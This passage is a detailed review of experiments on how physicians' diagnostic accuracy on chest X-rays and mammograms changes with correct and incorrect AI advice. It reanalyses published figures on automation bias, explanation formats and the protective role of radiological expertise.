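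They also point out that internists and emergency physicians with arrows and AI-labelled advice scored 86.8%, almost as much as radiologists who had neither (88.0%). This compares the non-specialists' most favourable condition with the radiologists' least favourable one. Radiologists with arrows and AI-labelled advice scored 94.6%.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* provides separate evidence that specialists can gain from explanations. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, with or without an explanation of the AI's output. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to films with and without lesions, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without (p = 0.010).

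### Seeing the finding or taking it on trust

When all the advice is correct, accuracy is the rate at which physicians accept it, so a physician who accepted the advice on every film without opening the image would have scored 100%.

Arrows could raise that rate in two ways. Suppose an arrow points to the top of the right lung and the advice is "pneumothorax". One physician follows the arrow, sees the thin line she had overlooked, and agrees. Another reasons that an adviser able to point to the exact spot must be reliable, and agrees without looking closely. The score is the same whether a physician learned something from the arrow or deferred to it.

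Wrong advice would distinguish physicians who check the advice from those who defer to it. If the advice is "rib fracture" and an arrow points to an intact rib, the arrow makes checking easier because it shows the physician exactly which rib to inspect. But it makes a physician who defers more likely to be misled.

Gaube and colleagues deliberately left out wrong advice because they feared that, with only eight films, a few mistakes would lead physicians to dismiss the adviser. They still expected that their physicians would have followed wrong advice, partly because acceptance of right advice without arrows did not differ significantly from the 2021 level (p = 0.09). This is weak evidence, because a p value of 0.09 does not establish that the two rates are equal, and physicians' response to right advice is little indication of how they would respond to wrong advice.

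Arrows changed the physicians' confidence by only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale in either group, which surprised the team. Physicians who had just seen a finding they would otherwise have missed might be expected to feel surer of the diagnosis. The small change is a weak sign that some of them may have merely gone along with the advice.

### Boxes and example images, with some wrong advice

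Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood of Johns Hopkins University led an experiment that again included wrong advice. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), summarises it. Between April and September 2022, 132 radiologists and 88 internists and emergency physicians in the United States, three quarters of them residents, read the eight films with advice from "ChestAId", a fictional AI system said to perform about as well as experts. As in 2021, each physician received correct advice on six films and wrong advice on two, chosen at random.

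Half of the design concerned the form of the explanation. Some physicians saw local explanations, which were boxes around the suspicious area. The rest saw *global explanations*, which show a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. For example, a suggestion of pneumonia came with a film of another patient's pneumonia. Three radiologists on the team prepared both kinds. Each suggestion also carried a confidence figure between 65% and 94%, which the team drew at random, so it did not indicate whether the advice was right.

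Prinster and colleagues also had physicians open the film before the advice appeared, whereas in the 2021 experiment the advice was there from the start. Physicians could form their own view first, but they did not have to record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so this experiment also lacks an unaided reading.

The results for the two groups together were as follows:

| | Local explanation (box) | Global explanation (example image) |
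|---|---|---|
| Correct with right advice | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Correct with wrong advice | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

Accuracy was clearly higher with boxes than with example images when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the 2.5-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The published standard errors for the two lower percentages are about one point each, which is too small for 191 and 238 readings; calculated from those counts, they are about three points each. With these larger errors, boxes may have lowered accuracy under wrong advice by as much as 11 points compared with example images, or raised it by as much as 6.

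Because this experiment included wrong advice, it allows a rough test of a question the arrows left open: whether boxes helped physicians tell right advice from wrong or only made them readier to agree. If boxes only made them readier to agree, then in the signal detection model the threshold for accepting advice would fall while d′ stayed the same. A shift large enough to raise accuracy with right advice from 85.3% to 92.8% would then lower accuracy with wrong advice from 26% to about 15%. The observed figure was 23.6%, about two standard errors higher than predicted, so boxes probably did help some physicians see the finding. The calculation treats every wrong final diagnosis as an acceptance of the advice, which is not quite true, and it ignores differences among films.

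Other experiments give little reason to expect explanations to help clinicians notice bad advice. In one described by the University of Michigan, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure, and half of them saw heatmaps explaining the AI's output. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a biased model with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the bias.

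Boxes drawn by radiologists are also better than many that software produces. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), researchers checked whether the brightest point of a model's heatmap lay inside the area radiologists had outlined for each of 520 findings. It did for 57.5% of findings with one type of neural network and 38.1% with another. Radiologists who marked a single point hit the area 88.8% of the time. Such software will sometimes give a physician the right diagnosis but mark the wrong place. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports that inaccurate explanations of correct advice made people perform worse.

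### How expertise changed the effect of confidence

Prinster and colleagues found one statistically significant effect of expertise on diagnostic accuracy, a three-way interaction. The advantage of boxes over example images depended on the stated confidence, and this dependence differed between the two groups. The analysis covers only cases where the advice was correct.

The figures below show how much boxes raised the log-odds of a correct diagnosis compared with example images. Zero means no difference.

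| Advantage of boxes over example images | Low stated confidence | High stated confidence | Change from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internists and emergency physicians | 0.07 | 1.62 | +1.55 |
| Radiologists | 1.12 | 0.56 | −0.56 |

For internists and emergency physicians, the form of the explanation made almost no difference when stated confidence was low, but boxes multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about five when stated confidence was high. For radiologists, boxes multiplied the odds by about three at low confidence and by less than two at high confidence.

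The interaction is the difference between the two changes, −0.56 − 1.55 = −2.11. The published coefficient is −1.05, half as large, presumably because the step from low to high confidence was two units in the model. The coefficient's p value is 0.04 after correction for multiple tests.

Prinster and colleagues say that boxes benefited non-specialists only at high confidence and radiologists only at low confidence. As in the arrow experiment, the claim about radiologists treats one significant result and one non-significant result as evidence of a difference. The benefit to radiologists was significant at low confidence (p = 0.008) but not at high confidence (p = 0.15). The benefit changed by 0.56 between the two levels, and the published p values imply that this change has a standard error of nearly 0.6, so radiologists may have responded in the same way at both levels. The change among the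 other physicians was 1.55, more than 2.5 times its standard error, and accounts for most of the interaction.

Boxes marking the finding on the image helped both groups almost equally. Averaged over the two confidence levels, the advantage of boxes was 0.845 for internists and emergency physicians and 0.84 for radiologists. This agrees with the 2023 experiment, in which arrows removed a similar share of each group's errors.

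The reason confidence mattered to the non-specialists is less clear. Prinster and colleagues suggest that a box with a high percentage was especially persuasive to them, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of example images with a low percentage. But to make the system realistic, the team also used tighter boxes and textbook examples when confidence was high, and looser boxes and subtler examples when it was low. Internists may have done better at 90% because they trusted the number, or because a tight box showed them exactly where to look, while radiologists could find the pneumonia inside a loose box anyway. Varying the percentage while keeping the box the same would distinguish these two possibilities. Either way, the result concerns whether physicians accepted correct advice, so it is about under-reliance and does not show which group was better protected from mistakes.

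### Agreeing faster

The team also introduced a measure called *simple trust*, which combines a physician's decision with the time spent considering the advice. In outline:

simple trust = agreement with the advice (positive) or disagreement (negative), in percent, ÷ seconds spent on the advice

If full agreement counts as 100%, a physician who agrees with the advice after 10 seconds scores 10, and one who agrees after 20 seconds scores 5. A physician who rejects it after 10 seconds scores −10. Slow decisions of either kind score near zero. Prinster and colleagues describe the measure as "reliance without verification".

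Boxes raised simple trust by 1.32 compared with example images. The increase was statistically significant and almost the same whether the advice was right (1.37) or wrong (1.32). Paul Yi, a radiologist and senior author of the study, told RSNA that both radiologists and non-radiologists tended to trust the diagnosis more quickly when they saw boxes. Chien-Ming Huang, another senior author, warned that this could lead to over-reliance.

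The warning is reasonable, but a fast response may not be a sign of trust. A box shows a physician where to look, so it shortens a careful check as well as a careless one. The physicians in this experiment had also looked at the film before timing began. Someone who had already spotted the pneumothorax would agree with "pneumothorax" at once and get a high score for reliance without verification, even though she had already checked.

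Physicians spent about 23 seconds on advice with example images and 19 on advice with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. Some of the difference in simple trust may just reflect the time needed to study a second film and compare it with the patient's. No physician received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes made physicians hastier than they would have been with a diagnosis alone.

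When the advice was wrong, simple trust could have risen because more physicians agreed with it or because the same number agreed faster. Only an increase in agreement would have produced more wrong diagnoses, and accuracy hardly differed between boxes and example images. The finding shows quicker decisions under wrong advice, which could plausibly lead to over-reliance, but it doesn't show that boxes caused more over-reliance than example images did.

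### Ratings of usefulness

The physicians' ratings of the advice are better evidence of a difference between the groups. After settling on a diagnosis, they rated how useful the advice had been, on a scale from −4 to 4. Radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points higher than wrong advice, and the other physicians rated it only 0.39 points higher. Here Prinster and colleagues compared the groups directly, and the 0.84-point difference was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.002).

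Gaube and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a different sample in their 2021 experiment. Physicians rated the quality of the advice on a seven-point scale. Among those who believed the advice came from AI, radiologists rated correct advice 1.00 point higher than incorrect advice, while internists and emergency physicians rated it 0.40 points higher. Based on the published standard errors, a difference of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

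In both studies, then, radiologists' opinions tracked the quality of the advice more closely than non-specialists' did. This indirectly supports the claim that expertise protects in the third sense, by helping physicians separate right advice from wrong. But the ratings may again reflect skill at reading films, since a radiologist who knows what a pneumothorax looks like will think less of advice that misses one. In the 2022 experiment, physicians also rated the advice after making their decision, so those who had just rejected a suggestion had an obvious reason to call it useless. And a low rating does not help a patient if the physician has already accepted the diagnosis.

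Prinster and colleagues' article gives accuracy under wrong advice only for all physicians together, and its main text reports no interaction between expertise and the correctness of the advice for diagnostic accuracy. The team has made its data public, so a natural next step would be to compare the two groups' accuracy under wrong advice.

The published totals limit how accurate radiologists could have been when the advice was wrong. Physicians gave 107 correct diagnoses in 429 readings with wrong advice, and radiologists made at least 253 of those readings. Even if radiologists had given all 107 correct diagnoses, they would have been right in no more than 42% of their readings with wrong advice, so most of their final diagnoses in those readings were wrong.

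### Why accuracy under wrong advice was lower than in 2021

In 2021, radiologists scored about 50% when given wrong advice, and the other physicians scored about 38%. At those rates, a group with the 2022 mix of specialties would have scored about 45%, but the physicians in 2022 scored 25%.

Much of the drop probably comes from the scoring. In 2021, any rejection of wrong advice counted as correct, whatever the physician typed instead. Prinster and colleagues counted only the right diagnosis as correct. If physicians rejected wrong advice equally often in both experiments, the scores imply that only about 55% of those who rejected it gave the right diagnosis. That seems believable for films chosen partly because they show abnormalities in places where readers often miss them.

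Accuracy with right advice fits this account. The change in scoring should matter much less when the advice is right, since a physician who accepts it is correct under both rules. At the 2021 rates, a group with the 2022 mix of physicians would have scored about 84%, close to the 85.3% physicians scored with example images. So the 2022 physicians do not seem to have been worse readers overall.

Other changes may have contributed. Wrong advice in 2022 came with a box or an example image that a radiologist had prepared, and with a confidence figure of at least 65%, all of which could make a mistake more convincing. The answer form already contained the suggested diagnosis, so accepting it took less effort than typing a new one. The stricter scoring was partly offset because a physician who edited a wrong suggestion into the right diagnosis could now get credit. Physicians also looked at the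 film before they saw the advice, and the team excluded 54 people who failed attention checks, both of which should have improved accuracy.

The stricter rule better reflects what happens to a patient, who gains little when a doctor replaces one wrong diagnosis with another. It would probably also have widened the radiologists' 12.6-point advantage under wrong advice in 2021, because the looser rule likely inflated the internists' and emergency physicians' scores more than the radiologists'.

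## Experiments that include readings without advice

The experiments on the eight 2021 films recorded how often physicians accepted wrong advice, but not how many of those physicians would have misread the film on their own. Other teams collected unaided readings, which makes it possible to estimate the harm from wrong advice. One of these teams gave radiologists and other physicians the same mistaken AI output and concluded that the non-radiologists were more vulnerable to it, but its data are too limited to support that conclusion. Several larger comparisons found that non-radiologists usually gain more from AI on average, but average gain does not measure vulnerability to wrong advice.

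### Two ways to get a baseline

The most direct way to tell whether advice caused an error is to ask the same physician about the same case with and without it. Each pair of answers then falls into one of four cells:

| | Right with advice | Wrong with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | Kept a right answer | Harmful change |
| Wrong alone | Helpful change | Stayed wrong |

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers with and without advice, though not for chest X-rays. Its 46 physicians answered 736 cases in total, and advice from a language model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong alone switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when the model was right. Those who had been right alone kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong (95% interval 51.0 to 78.4).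 They therefore gave up about a third of their right answers when the model was wrong, a loss that the rise in average accuracy does not show.

In some studies, physicians answer first without advice and then with it minutes later. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, six intensive care physicians recorded whether they saw a pneumothorax, then viewed the same film with the AI's heatmap and recorded a final diagnosis before moving on to the next film. This design records every changed answer, but it may make physicians look more resistant to advice than they are at work. Someone who has just written "no pneumothorax" has already searched the film and may not want to back down, whereas Dr A in the earlier example read the suggestion first and never formed her own view. A second look can also change an answer without any advice, and researchers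 will attribute those changes to the AI unless some readers take a second look without it.

The alternative is to randomly choose which films each physician reads with advice and which without. No physician reads the same film twice, and the advice can be shown from the start. But this design measures only the average effect of advice. If wrong advice causes five physicians to miss a pneumothorax but prompts five others to look again and find it, average accuracy stays the same.

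### Real AI mistakes on hard films

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) used different films for the two conditions. They recruited 25 radiologists and 44 physicians from anaesthesiology, internal medicine, emergency medicine and surgery. Each participant read 12 chest films online and chose from 14 possible diagnoses. The films showed a nodule or mass, an enlarged heart, a pneumothorax or an effusion.

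Of the 12 films, three came without AI help, three with only the AI's diagnosis, three with the diagnosis and a heatmap, and three with the diagnosis and four example films of the same disease. The team devised the last format to encourage physicians to check the AI's answer by comparison. Experts wrote the wrong advice in the 2021 experiment, but here the mistakes came from a neural network. The team chose films so that the network was right on two thirds of them.

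| Physicians' accuracy | Films the AI got right | Films the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and example films | 69% | 27% |

With only the AI's diagnosis, physicians scored 37 points lower on films the AI got wrong than on films it got right. It would be easy to blame wrong advice for all of that. But physicians who saw no advice also scored 21 points lower on those films, so the films that defeated the network were hard for people too. The 37 points can be split up as follows:

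benefit of right advice: 64 − 45 = 19 points

difference in difficulty: 45 − 24 = 21 points

harm from wrong advice: 24 − 27 = −3 points

gap: 19 + 21 − 3 = 37 points

In the 2021 experiment, the difficulty term was zero on average because the films given wrong advice were chosen at random. Here the difficulty term is the largest of the three, and the harm is slightly negative, so physicians did no worse with wrong advice than with none.

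Solomon and colleagues conclude that physicians fell back on their own expertise when the AI was wrong, but elsewhere in the paper they say that physicians trusted the AI too much. The accuracy figures don't show which is true, because a physician who would have been wrong anyway could have switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis without changing accuracy. Testing this would require comparing how often physicians chose the AI's particular mistake with and without its advice. The team looked at agreement between physicians and AI, but it presents its results as accuracy.

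Physicians also had very little accuracy to lose. They got only 24% of these films right without advice, so if wrong advice had overturned a third of their right answers, accuracy would have fallen by just 8 points. The experiment could easily have missed a drop that small, because the two figures being compared, 24% without advice and 27% with wrong advice, are each based on about 69 readings. If the readings are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 18.

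### Were the non-radiologists more vulnerable?

The paper describes radiologists as "less reliant on AI and more resilient to errors" and non-radiologists as more vulnerable to wrong predictions. It also says that accuracy with wrong AI advice was close to unaided accuracy, regardless of expertise. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if wrong advice didn't reduce either group's accuracy, neither group was more vulnerable in the sense of being harmed more.

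Most of the specialty figures discussed in the paper are for films the AI got right. On those, radiologists scored about 60% with the AI's diagnosis only, 50% with a heatmap and 65% with example films. Solomon and colleagues report that non-radiologists scored 20 points higher than radiologists with a heatmap, or about 70%. The overall averages imply that non-radiologists scored roughly 66% with the diagnosis only and 71% with example films. They therefore did better than radiologists with every form of AI help, the reverse of the 2021 result for correct advice.

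The radiologists may have discounted correct advice, which would be under-reliance. The result could also be due to chance, since each of the radiologists' figures comes from only about 50 readings. Neither explanation concerns wrong advice.

Showing that non-radiologists are more vulnerable to wrong advice would require comparing how much accuracy each group lost on the films the AI got wrong. The paper reports no such test, and the sample was probably too small for one. Even with all three forms of AI help pooled, radiologists made only about 75 readings with wrong advice and about 25 unaided readings of the same kind of film. The other physicians made about 132 and 44. If about a quarter of these readings were right, the difference in accuracy loss between the groups has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Wrong advice could have lowered non-radiologists' accuracy by 15 points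 more than radiologists', and the experiment would probably not have detected the difference.

### Deliberately biased advice in hospital medicine

A larger experiment did find clear harm, but it had no comparison with radiologists. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the University of Michigan study in which heatmaps did not help clinicians recognise a biased model. Its 457 clinicians worked in 13 US states, according to The Hospitalist.

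Each clinician judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure that included chest X-rays, and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two of the cases came without AI, to establish baseline accuracy (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Others came with predictions from a standard model or from one that the team had made systematically biased.

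Standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 points over the baseline, and biased predictions lowered it by 11.3, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). With explanations, the drop was the 9.1 points mentioned earlier. A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. If p is the share of patients for whom the software behaves like the standard model, the gains and losses with explanations cancel when

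4.4 × p = 9.1 × (1 − p)

which gives a p of about 67%. The software would have to behave normally for two thirds of patients before clinicians were better off with it than without it. The standard model's ordinary mistakes are already included in the 4.4 points.

The harm from wrong advice was probably easier to detect in Jabbour and colleagues' Michigan experiment than in Solomon and colleagues' experiment. Jabbour and colleagues created the bias themselves, whereas Solomon and colleagues used films that a network had misread and that most physicians also misread. The Michigan clinicians therefore probably had more correct answers that wrong advice could change, and there were over six times as many clinicians. Their drop in accuracy is good evidence that wrong advice harms generalists. Radiologists' accuracy might have dropped less, or just as much.

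### Who gains more from the same software

Reader studies of chest X-ray software offer the most direct comparisons of benefit. Each reader usually reads a set of films alone, then reads the same films with AI after a gap meant to let memories fade. Many of these studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen abnormal film a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

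*Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 physicians from radiology, emergency medicine, family medicine and internal medicine. Most of the research team worked for Imagen Technologies, which developed the AI software. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 readers in Taiwan, from qualified radiologists to junior radiographers. *Nonradiology Health Care Professionals Significantly Benefit From AI Assistance* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2024) added a reading with AI to the 2021 Munich study, using the same 563 emergency films and nine readers.

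| | Readers | AUC alone | AUC with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, any abnormality | Radiologists | 0.865 | 0.900 |
| | Internists | 0.800 | 0.895 |
| Ho and colleagues, pneumothorax | Qualified radiologists | 0.908 | 0.933 |
| | Doctors in postgraduate training | 0.711 | 0.832 |
| Rudolph and colleagues, pneumothorax | Radiology residents | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| | Non-radiology residents | 0.846 | 0.974 |

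The less specialised readers gained more in all three studies. In the Munich study, non-radiology residents raised the share of pneumothoraces they caught from 71% to 93% at a fixed rate of false alarms, while radiology residents went from 98% to 99%. Anderson and colleagues say that the software "eliminated the gap" between radiologists and the other physicians, but their only evidence is that the remaining difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.092).

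A large gain does not show that readers judged well when to trust the software. In the Taiwanese study, the AI alone scored 0.965, higher than any group of readers achieved with its help, so a reader who simply copied its scores would have beaten the qualified radiologists. When the software is that good on the test films, deferring to it and checking it carefully both raise the score, and readers who start low can gain more either way.

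The design of these studies may also exaggerate the gains. The Munich residents read the films with AI about 12 months after reading them alone, so they had another year of clinical experience. The team's reference standard included qualified radiologists' readings from the second round, when they also used AI. If the software misled the radiologists, a resident who made the same mistake would have been marked correct. In Taiwan, everyone read the films without AI first, so practice with them may account for part of the improvement.

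Ho and colleagues directly tested whether the benefit of AI differed between junior and senior readers, and found that it did (p = 0.03). Skin folds can look like a pneumothorax. On films without them, their statistical model implies that AI multiplied the odds of a correct reading by about 2.1 for juniors and 1.4 for seniors. But the senior group included experienced radiographers, and the junior group included radiology residents in their first two years, so the result reflects experience at least as much as specialist training.

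Not every study finds a larger gain for non-radiologists. In *Development and External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Method*, all four groups of readers improved by about 8 points:

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced non-radiologists | 68.1% | 76.6% |
| Less experienced radiologists | 68.8% | 77.3% |
| More experienced non-radiologists | 75.7% | 83.6% |
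| More experienced radiologists | 80.7% | 88.6% |

Errors fell by the same number of points in both groups. The experienced radiologists made fewer errors to begin with, so the drop was about 41% of their errors, compared with 27% for the less experienced non-radiologists.

A net gain in accuracy can include harmful changes. The percentages for less experienced non-radiologists correspond to 96 correct readings out of 141 without AI and 108 with it. The 12 extra correct readings could result from 12 helpful changes and no harmful ones, or equally from 20 helpful changes and 8 harmful ones. The comparisons by specialty in all four studies average over right and wrong AI output, so they do not show which group changed more right answers to wrong ones.

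Anderson and colleagues do report one reassuring figure. Specificity, the share of normal findings that readers correctly called normal, rose from 84.3% to 87.0% with AI, so the software prevented more false alarms than it caused. However, this is a net figure for all specialties combined.

### Emergency physicians and an AI that was always right

The Medical Republic's *AI boosts emergency doctors' accuracy on chest x-rays* describes an Australian experiment in which 200 emergency doctors worked through 18 cases with and without AI. With AI, diagnostic accuracy rose by 5.9% overall and by 11.8% among senior resident medical officers, who gained the most.

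The Turkish study *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* recorded an answer for every film before participants saw the AI's marks. The 231 participants were 119 general practitioners, 59 emergency medicine residents and 53 emergency medicine specialists. They judged 20 films, half of them with a pneumothorax, then saw the AI's marks and said whether they would order a CT scan. For the five subtle pneumothoraces, physicians first answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After the AI marked the finding, they chose a CT scan in 211 of those cases, or 62%.

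The other 128 look like cases of under-reliance, though some of those physicians may have accepted the AI's finding and thought a scan unnecessary. The survey did not ask for a second diagnosis.

The study's main measure of benefit counted a pneumothorax as caught if the physician either saw it at first or ordered a scan afterwards. The share of subtle cases caught rose from 54.8% to 85.0%, with nearly the same gain for general practitioners (29.7 points), residents (31.9) and specialists (29.4). But this measure can't fall, because a physician who saw the pneumothorax at first and then changed her mind would still count as having caught it.

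About 30% of the answer pairs were also logically inconsistent by the team's definition. When the team excluded them, the overall rise in intended CT scans shrank from 18.6 points to 5.1, although the rise for subtle pneumothoraces remained substantial at 18.6 points.

More importantly for over-reliance, the team used only films on which the AI was right, so physicians had no wrong output to follow. The paper still suggests that some of the inconsistent answers may reflect automation bias, with physicians abandoning a correct first answer after wrong AI output. In subtle cases, the specialists were right to respond to the AI because it had correctly marked a pneumothorax, but the paper takes their 42.6-point shift towards CT as a sign that experience is not a sufficient safeguard.

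In practice this software makes mistakes. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compared a version of it with a single emergency physician. The software added most for pneumothorax, nodules and rib fractures, while the physician more often caught collapsed areas of lung, fluid in the lungs and hazy patches that the software missed.

### Large gains and greater harm together

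The Turkish paper also warns that inexperienced readers benefit most from a correct alert and may suffer most from a wrong one. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study that compared participants' answers before and after AI feedback, supports the second point. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points among all participants and by 13.0 among students. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 among students. The students were not physicians, so the result is only indirect evidence about internists and emergency doctors.

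An average would barely show this difference if the software were usually right. For example, if it were right on 95% of examinations and its effects stayed the same, the average gain would be 12.5 points for all participants and 11.9 for students.

It takes only a little algebra to see how a group can gain more on average and still suffer more from wrong advice. Let *a* be the share of films that physicians read correctly alone, and *q* the share on which the advice is right. When the advice is right, physicians correct a share *r* of their own errors. When it is wrong, they abandon a share *s* of their own right answers. If *a* is the same for both kinds of film, and nobody drops a right answer that the advice supports, then

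average change = q × (1 − a) × r − (1 − q) × a × s

The following numbers are invented, with advice that is right 90% of the time:

| | Radiologists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone (*a*) | 85% | 65% |
| Own errors corrected under right advice (*r*) | 60% | 60% |
| Own right answers abandoned under wrong advice (*s*) | 20% | 40% |
| Accuracy gained under right advice | 9 points | 21 points |
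| Accuracy lost under wrong advice | 17 points | 26 points |
| Average change | +6.4 points | +16.3 points |

The non-specialists gain far more on average because they have more errors to correct and the advice is usually right. They also lose more when the advice is wrong, because they are twice as likely to abandon a correct answer. A reader study would report only the bottom row.

However, wrong advice does not necessarily harm non-specialists more, because their lower skill leaves them fewer right answers to lose. If both groups abandoned 30% of the right answers that wrong advice contradicted, radiologists would lose 25.5 percentage points and non-specialists 19.5. Both losses would be smaller if the software mostly failed on films that physicians also misread, as it did in Solomon and colleagues' experiment.

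## Differences in experience among radiologists

Junior and senior radiologists differ mainly in time in practice, whereas radiologists and internists differ in several ways, including formal training, daily work and contact with patients. If the first years of training provide most of the protection, a radiologist with three years of experience may resist wrong advice as well as one with twenty, and both may do better than an internist.

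When researchers have deliberately given wrong advice, the most experienced radiologists have tended to follow it less. But in a study of 140 radiologists, years of experience barely predicted how much AI helped or hurt them on average.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The clearest effect of experience appears in breast imaging. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using BI-RADS, standard categories that help doctors decide on next steps in care. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and the years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

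| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average experience | 2.8 years | 5.4 years | 15.2 years |
| Correct when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists scored 25.7 points higher than the inexperienced ones but still gave the wrong category more than half the time. The published standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about 13 to 38 points for the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even with only five people in the very experienced group.

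The inexperienced and moderately experienced groups differed by 5 points, with an interval of roughly −6 to 16. Their average experience differed by 2.6 years, about the same as the gap between the radiologists and the other physicians in the 2021 experiment. If experience had a similar effect on reading chest films, it would explain less than half of the radiologists' 12.6-point advantage under wrong advice in 2021, although the interval is wide enough to include the whole advantage.

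A radiologist can give a wrong rating without following the suggestion, by choosing a different wrong category. Dratsch and colleagues therefore also scored how strongly the suggestions biased the ratings. When the suggested category was too high, the average bias score was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. The inexperienced group differed significantly from both other groups.

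Diagnostic Imaging reports that the team acknowledged having no readings without AI for comparison. The three groups scored similarly when the suggestions were right, but this doesn't show that they were equally skilled, since right suggestions would have raised everyone's score. Suppose that, on the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 50% without AI and the very experienced ones 75%. Both groups would then have lost about 30 points, or 60% of the inexperienced radiologists' right answers and 39% of the very experienced radiologists'. Experience would have reduced the harm measured as a share of right answers, but not in points.

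### What ten right answers do to trust

According to Sánchez, the opening run of right suggestions served to establish the system's credibility. A short calculation shows how much trust such a run can justify. Suppose a radiologist knows nothing about the system and considers every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely. After *n* right suggestions in a row, her best estimate of the chance that the next one is right is

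(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

which is 11/12, or 92%, after ten. For the next 40 mammograms, the true figure was 70%. A system with 70% accuracy would get its first ten suggestions right only about 3% of the time, so the run was misleading evidence. Some of the trust that followed was therefore a sensible inference and not a bias.

The calculation assumes that the radiologist can tell that the ten suggestions are right. She also has to notice when they start to go wrong, which is presumably easier with 15 years of practice. That may be one reason the very experienced group resisted more. According to RSNA's release, reading times also fell during the experiment for both inexperienced and experienced readers, perhaps because they trusted the system more or had got used to the software.

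If an AI product is right 95% of the time, its first ten answers would all be right about 60% of the time. A radiologist who came to trust the product after such a start would be mostly justified, but would have little reason to suspect the rare mistake.

### A mammogram experiment with unaided readings

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms first without AI, then with AI suggestions, and finally with suggestions and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. The team secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one BI-RADS category, which made them wrong but plausible.

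For half of these altered cases, the radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding, and they followed it 36.1% of the time. For the other half, they recorded their own rating first, and in 33.9% of cases they then changed a correct rating towards the wrong suggestion. Recording a rating first therefore seems to have given little protection.

| Altered cases in which the wrong suggestion misled the radiologist | Least experienced | Most experienced |
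|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown first | 41.7% | 30.0% |
| Suggestion shown after a first rating | 38.3% | 28.3% |

The trend matches Dratsch and colleagues' result but is much weaker evidence. The percentages correspond to 48 misled readings out of 120 for the least experienced pair and 35 out of 120 for the most experienced. Even if every reading were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 11-point difference would run from about −1 to 23 points. Because each group had only two people, the difference may reflect individual habits rather than experience.

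Radiologists made roughly half as many errors with heatmaps. Among the least experienced, the error rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0% when the AI's suggestion came first, close to the one in six that AuntMinnieEurope reports for the most experienced. But the heatmap session always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the mammograms for the third time. The team had also altered the suggested category, so a heatmap based on the AI's original output may have contradicted it and revealed the mistake, which might not happen with a real AI error.

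Junior radiologists can also have good reasons to revise a reading after seeing AI advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had revised their mammogram readings. When they changed the category, they gave several reasons about equally often, including that the AI had pointed out something they had missed and that they trusted it more than their own judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. If a resident becomes more confident in a rating without looking at the image again, the rating is no more accurate than before.

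### Sham AI on chest radiographs

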